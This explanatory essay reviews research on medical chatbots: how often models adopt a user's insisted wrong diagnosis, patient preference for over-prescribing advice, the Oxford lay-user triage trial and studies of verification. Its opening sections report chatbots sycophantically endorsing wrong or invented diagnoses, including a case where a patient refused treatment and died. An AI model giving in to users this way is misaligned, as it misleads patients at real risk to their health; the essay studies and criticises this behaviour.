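A chatbot's agreement with the user is good evidence only if the chatbot would have reached the same diagnosis without knowing what the user thought. Chatbots tend to agree with users even at the expense of accuracy, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*.

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, measured how often models adopt a wrong diagnosis that the user insists on. They rewrote 1,391 medical cases in the first person and had nine models list five possible conditions for each. Another model then played the patient and insisted on the same wrong diagnosis in three messages, without adding any symptoms. After the third message, the models had moved that diagnosis to the top of the list in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was similar to the right one, as a real user's guess might be.

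Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did better. They were the two models people were most likely to use, because they were free in popular chatbots at the time. With similar diagnoses, Claude Sonnet 5 gave in 10.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 15.7%. Some models also accepted a disease the researchers made up. Gemma-3-27B did so in half of its conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

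The models changed their top diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations when the simulated patient only expressed mild doubt, without naming a disease. Some of the apparent agreement with a patient's suggested disease may therefore reflect a general tendency to change a diagnosis when it is questioned, with the suggestion as the obvious replacement.

Models gave in most often, 43.0% of the time, when a patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing. That history might reasonably make a doctor reconsider, so not every change is necessarily sycophancy, but it doesn't justify adopting a diagnosis that doesn't fit the symptoms. Manoranjan and colleagues describe the real case of Joe Riley, a man with leukaemia who was convinced by a chatbot in 2025 that he had a rare complication, which he didn't have. He refused the treatment his oncologist recommended, and by the time he agreed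 to it, it was too late to save him.

Models endorse a user's false belief less often when the user states it at the start. In *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), five models answered 500 medical questions under many conditions, for a total of 1.2 million trials. They endorsed a false claim 2.53% of the time when it came with the question, and 6.99% of the time when the user raised it only after the model had answered correctly. The second figure varied from 0.4% to 14.1% between models, and none of the five was a closed model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude.

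The models abandoned a correct first answer more often when the challenge came from a supposed physician (9.0% of challenges) than from a supposed layperson (5.1%). Invented evidence made models more likely to accept a false claim in the first message, but less likely to accept one after they had answered. Ping and colleagues suggest that a model examines the evidence more closely when it doesn't have to answer the medical question at the same time.

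The rates in the two studies differ partly because Manoranjan and colleagues had the patient insist three times, while Ping and colleagues allowed one challenge. Many of the questions in the second study also had a settled answer, whereas a list of symptoms often leaves room for doubt. Both studies used scripted or simulated users, and real people may give up sooner or argue better.

Sycophancy makes a chatbot's agreement less informative. The reader who was 60% sure could become 88% sure because the AI endorsed wrong guesses only 15% of the time. If it endorsed them 32% of the time and everything else stayed the same, its agreement would justify only 77% confidence. A user can't tell from the reply how often the chatbot endorses wrong guesses. If the woman with chest pain insists she has a pulled muscle until the chatbot drops the embolism from its list, she may well rate the new answer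 higher than the old one.

### Expecting a particular treatment

Users may also expect a particular treatment, so an answer with the right diagnosis can still disappoint them. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, studied this in Bangalore in July 2024. They chose three complaints for which Indian doctors often prescribe more than guidelines recommend: a cold, a toddler's viral diarrhoea and a tension headache.

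For each complaint, 100 adults compared two scripted chats. Both chatbots asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis. One then recommended the treatment in the guidelines, such as rest, fluids and, if needed, paracetamol for a cold. The other recommended what many patients would expect: an antibiotic for the cold, an antidiarrhoeal drug for the toddler and an injection for the headache.

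When asked whose advice they would accept, 54% of the 100 participants chose the prescribing chatbot for at least two of the three complaints. This is not significantly different from an even split, although Raghunath and colleagues describe it as a majority rejecting guideline advice. The evidence for a difference by education is much stronger, with 64% of people with a degree preferring the guideline chatbot, compared with 28% of those without one.

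Many participants saw a prescription as a sign of a competent doctor. One said that the guideline chatbot's remark about not needing medicines "seems like a scam", and another thought the prescribing chatbot sounded more like a doctor because it gave "a big medicine name". Some also found the prescribing chatbot smarter or more empathetic, although the conversations were almost identical up to the treatment. But people can accept advice without believing it is accurate. One participant knew that zinc was a recognised treatment for diarrhoea and still chose the other chatbot because it seemed smarter.

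A short explanation changed the result. Another 100 people compared the prescribing chatbot with one that gave the guideline treatment and explained why it was not recommending the usual alternative. For the cold, it added that antibiotics are for bacterial infections. This time 85% preferred the guideline advice. Participants read the explanation beside a chatbot that prescribed the rejected treatment, and this contrast favoured the explanation. The effect might be smaller for someone using a single chatbot.

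The same approach might work for a suspected diagnosis. A chatbot could tell the woman with chest pain why a pulled muscle wouldn't explain her fever, instead of leaving the pulled muscle off the list or putting it first to please her. Nobody appears to have tested whether users would find that answer more accurate or just more annoying.

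## Do people who trust an answer make the right decision?

Trusting an answer leads to a good decision only if the advice is right and the reader understands it and acts on it. Participants in Shekar and colleagues' study leaned towards following even low-accuracy answers, but they were only imagining what they would do. People often rely on these replies for real decisions too. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

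To find out whether chatbots improve such decisions, researchers have to compare people who use one with people who don't. The largest published trial of this kind comes from the University of Oxford.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the Oxford team's study of 1,298 UK adults, recruited online between August and October 2024. Each participant worked through one or two of ten medical scenarios as though they were at home with the symptoms. In one, a 20-year-old student got a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Others involved gallstones, pneumonia and a common cold. The descriptions included irrelevant details about the person's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

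The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group chatted with GPT-4o, one with Llama 3, and one with Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the website of the NHS, Britain's health service. Each group produced 600 responses.

Participants chose one of five dispositions (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance) and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right disposition for each. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions, and participants got credit for naming any one of them.

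The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no participant involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
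| Participant chose the right disposition | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% |

When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%, on average. People using the same models did far worse at naming conditions, and those using GPT-4o or Command R+ also did significantly worse at choosing a disposition.

The paper's abstract describes chatbot users as no better than the control group on either task, but they were significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, though at most about 48% of its responses did so. The control group was also more likely to name a dangerous condition. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what level of care to seek. Only about 43% of all choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended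 to underestimate the urgency.

In a plain-language summary, the researchers say that people are "better off not using chatbots". This fits the results for naming conditions but overstates the results for disposition, where using a chatbot made no measurable difference. The control group also had an unusually good alternative in the NHS website, which is free, reliable and written for the same health system as the five options. A chatbot might compare better in a country without such a site.

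Scoring also explains part of the gap between the models and their users. Wrong conditions weren't penalized, so a longer list was more likely to include a right one, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But list length can't explain the results for disposition, where everyone picked one option and GPT-4o's users still scored at least 20 percentage points below GPT-4o alone.

### Where the information was lost

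Participants often left information out of what they told the chatbot. On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers asked them directly for relevant conditions, but in only about 69% when participants described the symptoms themselves. Some of this drop may have come from what people asked, since a participant who wanted to know only whether to see a doctor might not have got a list of conditions.

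The team read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed, and in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people limited what the model could suggest by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

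In two conversations about bleeding around the brain, both participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. A sudden start is an important clue to this kind of bleeding, so GPT-4o was right to give it some weight. But a severe headache with a stiff neck is alarming even without that detail, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began. The participant who got the bad advice could not have known that leaving out the sudden start had changed it.

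The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing information. Two gave a correct first reply and then added wrong suggestions as the participant supplied more details. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. One told a participant in a British study to call both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Even when the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answers. At best, about half of those who had seen one went on to name one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were relevant. If they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions, about 34% would have been relevant, so their own judgement added less than five percentage points. This is weak discrimination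 again, this time between the conditions within an answer. (It isn't a pure test, because participants could also list conditions that the chatbot had not mentioned.)

The way chatbots phrase their advice may make it harder to choose the right action. *CARE-Bench* describes replies that contain relevant medical content but send mixed signals about what to do. Someone who felt dizzy after skipping a meal and quickly recovered may need only brief self-care advice, while dizziness with weakness on one side of the body is an emergency. A reply can describe both possibilities accurately without saying which applies, leaving the reader to make the decision they wanted help with.

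### Were confident participants right more often?

The Oxford participants rated how confident they were in their choice of disposition. They were more confident on average when the choice was right (p < 0.0001), so they had some sense of when they were wrong. However, most choices were wrong, and with 2,400 responses even a small difference in confidence would be statistically significant.

Participants' opinion of chatbots was a worse guide to how well they had done. After the task, those who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes (p < 0.0001), even though they had named relevant conditions less often and chosen the right disposition no more often. Using a chatbot doesn't by itself explain this difference, because participants who had used Llama 3 or Command R+ were no more willing to recommend chatbots than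 the control group.

GPT-4o chose the right disposition most often when tested alone, so its users may have noticed that it was a good model, but using it didn't help them decide. They also didn't know how the other groups had done, and a user who is pleased with a chatbot can't easily tell whether a search engine would have served them better.

The researchers used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, so the results may not hold for people who are actually ill.

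### An app that helped and a chatbot that didn't

Participants in the Oxford trial had to describe the case themselves, so a poor description could make the advice worse. An earlier German experiment did not include that step. In *Technology-Supported Self-Triage Decision Making* (March 2024), Kopka, Wang and colleagues gave 600 people without professional medical training one case each, taken from descriptions that real patients had written while deciding where to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care. They then saw a screen with advice on the same case from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that asks structured questions about symptoms, and chose again. They did not have a live conversation with either tool.

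| Right choices | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Doctor needed, but no emergency | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care enough | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada's advantage came mainly from the self-care cases. Before any advice, most people wanted to see a doctor for problems they could have treated at home. Some of them decided against it after using Ada, while a few more people wanted an appointment after reading ChatGPT's advice. Of the participants who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's advice, 39 chose more urgent care and 11 chose less urgent care. With Ada, 32 chose more urgent care and 48 chose less urgent care.

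ChatGPT may have helped people even though its total did not change. More of them recognised emergencies after reading its advice, and missing an emergency is far worse than making a needless appointment. But judging by the percentages, only about 22 people in each group had an emergency case, and neither group's improvement was statistically significant.

This experiment shows that poor conversations aren't the only obstacle, since ChatGPT received every description in full and its readers still made no better decisions overall. One reason may be that the models of the time were not much more accurate than laypeople. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found accuracy of 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. A layperson who always followed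 a model at the lower end of the models' range might gain very little.

The German study should also show whether people followed good advice more often than bad advice, which is the most important question about trust. The 2024 preprint reports that 28% of people who were right at first but got wrong advice from Ada abandoned their right choice (8 of 29), while 37% of those who were wrong and got right advice corrected themselves (63 of 170). These figures can't be right, because if 53.2% of Ada's 301 users were right at the start, only about 141 were wrong, which is fewer than the 170 reported to have received right advice. The figures for ChatGPT have a similar problem, since the preprint gives 38 of 52 as 57% when it is 73%. The counts therefore can't be used to judge how well people chose which advice to follow, though the accuracy results don't depend on them.

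Interviews with 24 other people give some idea of how they chose. They readily accepted advice that matched their own experience, much as Landrum and colleagues' participants favoured advice that fitted common sense. They put more trust in replies that mentioned details they had typed. When the advice contradicted what they believed, they tended to choose more urgent care. One participant had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first.

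### Would newer models change the result?

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are obsolete, and the Oxford researchers accept that newer models will probably do better on medical tests, but they doubt that users will benefit as much. Their doubt is well founded for naming conditions, because the models alone already succeeded in 94.9% of cases and better medical knowledge could add very little. The losses came when people described the symptoms and used the reply. A model that asks better questions could reduce those losses. In Breda and colleagues' study, the versions of Google's chatbot that questioned users produced more accurate lists than the ordinary version. Disposition had much more room for improvement, since the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time.

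Researchers have mostly tested newer models without lay users. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 both recognised all 28 emergencies, but across all 112 cases they chose the right level of care only 42.0% and 45.5% of the time, and on average they judged cases to be more urgent than they were. In *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, 16 ChatGPT models each assessed 45 cases ten times. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which also had no human participants, argues that the way researchers set up such tests causes some of the failures.

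OpenAI raised a similar objection to the Mount Sinai study. According to Advisory Board (2026), a spokesperson said that the health version of ChatGPT is meant for people who ask follow-up questions and give more context. This is a fair criticism of a test that uses a single message, but conversation helps only if it brings out the missing facts. The Oxford participants could send as many messages as they liked, and they still did worse than the models did when given the whole case in a single prompt.

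A new model's success with simulated patients is poor evidence that it will help real ones. When the Oxford team had GPT-4o play the patient, its simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, well above the human participants. The simulated patients also did well at naming conditions in different scenarios from the ones where people did well.

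A large trial in China could provide better evidence. According to the registry record for NCT07250516, as reproduced by Syfrah (2025), it compares DeepSeek with ordinary search engines among 6,360 adults. Each participant reads one of 48 cases, lists up to three possible causes and chooses one of four levels of care, then answers again after using the assigned tool. Some participants use DeepSeek-R1, which, unlike the Oxford models, reasons step by step before it replies. With two equal groups, the trial could measure an overall difference in accuracy to within about 2.5 percentage points.

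The trial finished in July 2025, but no results seem to have appeared. The researchers submitted its registration in November 2025, after the trial had ended, so it can't show that they chose their measures in advance. They planned to exclude DeepSeek users who finished in under six minutes, but search engine users only if they finished in under three. This could make DeepSeek look more helpful than it is, because some of the excluded users may have accepted its first reply without thinking.

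Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging about the chatbot's safety under supervision, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients made better decisions than they would have without the chatbot.

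### Following and checking

Outside experiments, people seem fairly cautious about following a chatbot's advice but rarely check it. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people online about where they looked for health information. Of the 63 who had used chatbots, 30 (48%) had followed the advice and 12 (19%) had cross-checked it, so at least 18 had followed advice they hadn't cross-checked.

Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media, yet people rated the quality and trustworthiness of all these sources about equally. So trust ratings poorly predicted how often people acted on what they found. The rates for chatbots may be lower because people ask them about different things. Someone who asks what a medical term means, for example, has no advice to follow and little reason to check the answer. The survey also relied on people's memory, and it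 can't show whether the advice was right.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (*The Decision to Verify*, 2026) recorded what people did instead of asking them. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. The questions were about general knowledge, such as which man-eating animal has killed the most people, so the results may not apply to health.

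Trust in chatbots helped participants when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Take two people who each have a 50% chance of answering correctly, one with a right answer in front of them and the other with a wrong one. The study's estimates imply that if they were more trusting by one standard deviation, their chances would become about 63% and 41%. Trust made people more likely to accept whatever they saw. (Participants rated their trust after the task, so spotting errors may also have lowered it.)

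Whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the answer. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never visited any. More trusting people checked less. People were not detectably more likely to check the chatbot's wrong answers than its right ones (p = 0.92).

When the chatbot was wrong, participants who opened more ordinary web pages were not significantly more accurate, either. This is probably largely because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which online sources conflict or mislead. A patient who looks up a fever on the NHS website has a better chance of finding a clear answer. But Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments in which looking up a false news story made people 18% to 22% more likely to believe it.

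### Making readers more careful

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a warm tone affects people's judgement. Half the participants saw the neutral answers, and the other half saw the same content with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!". Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the tone was warm (p = 0.030), and Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads people to rely on chatbots too much.

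The results for right answers suggest a simpler explanation, which is that warmth makes people more likely to agree with any answer, right or wrong. Warmth appeared to increase agreement with right answers almost as much as with wrong ones, although the result for right answers just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). For someone with a 50% chance of agreeing, the estimates imply a rise to about 67% for a wrong answer and 66% for a right one. If these figures are roughly correct, warmth doesn't make people worse at telling right from wrong, but it is still dangerous when the answer is wrong. Developers who aim for high ratings also have a reason to add warmth, since the caregivers in Huang and colleagues' survey were more satisfied with answers they found empathetic.

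Every answer in the experiment came with working links to sources, but the linked pages made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. People who wanted to check an answer mostly ran their own searches. The experiment included no answers without links, so it can't show whether the links made wrong answers more convincing.

Explanations can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues describe a study in which people who used ChatGPT's explanations to check claims were less accurate when ChatGPT was wrong. They also describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues (not the team that studied patients' messages) on how an AI's expressions of uncertainty affect people answering medical questions. Those who searched the web were less likely to agree blindly with the AI and were more accurate. But people with access to the AI checked facts less often than those without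 it and were less accurate overall.

Any measure meant to stop people trusting wrong answers can look successful if researchers count only the wrong answers that people reject. When most answers are right, a measure that makes people doubt everything will also lead them to reject more correct answers than wrong ones, and some of those correct answers may be warnings to go to hospital.
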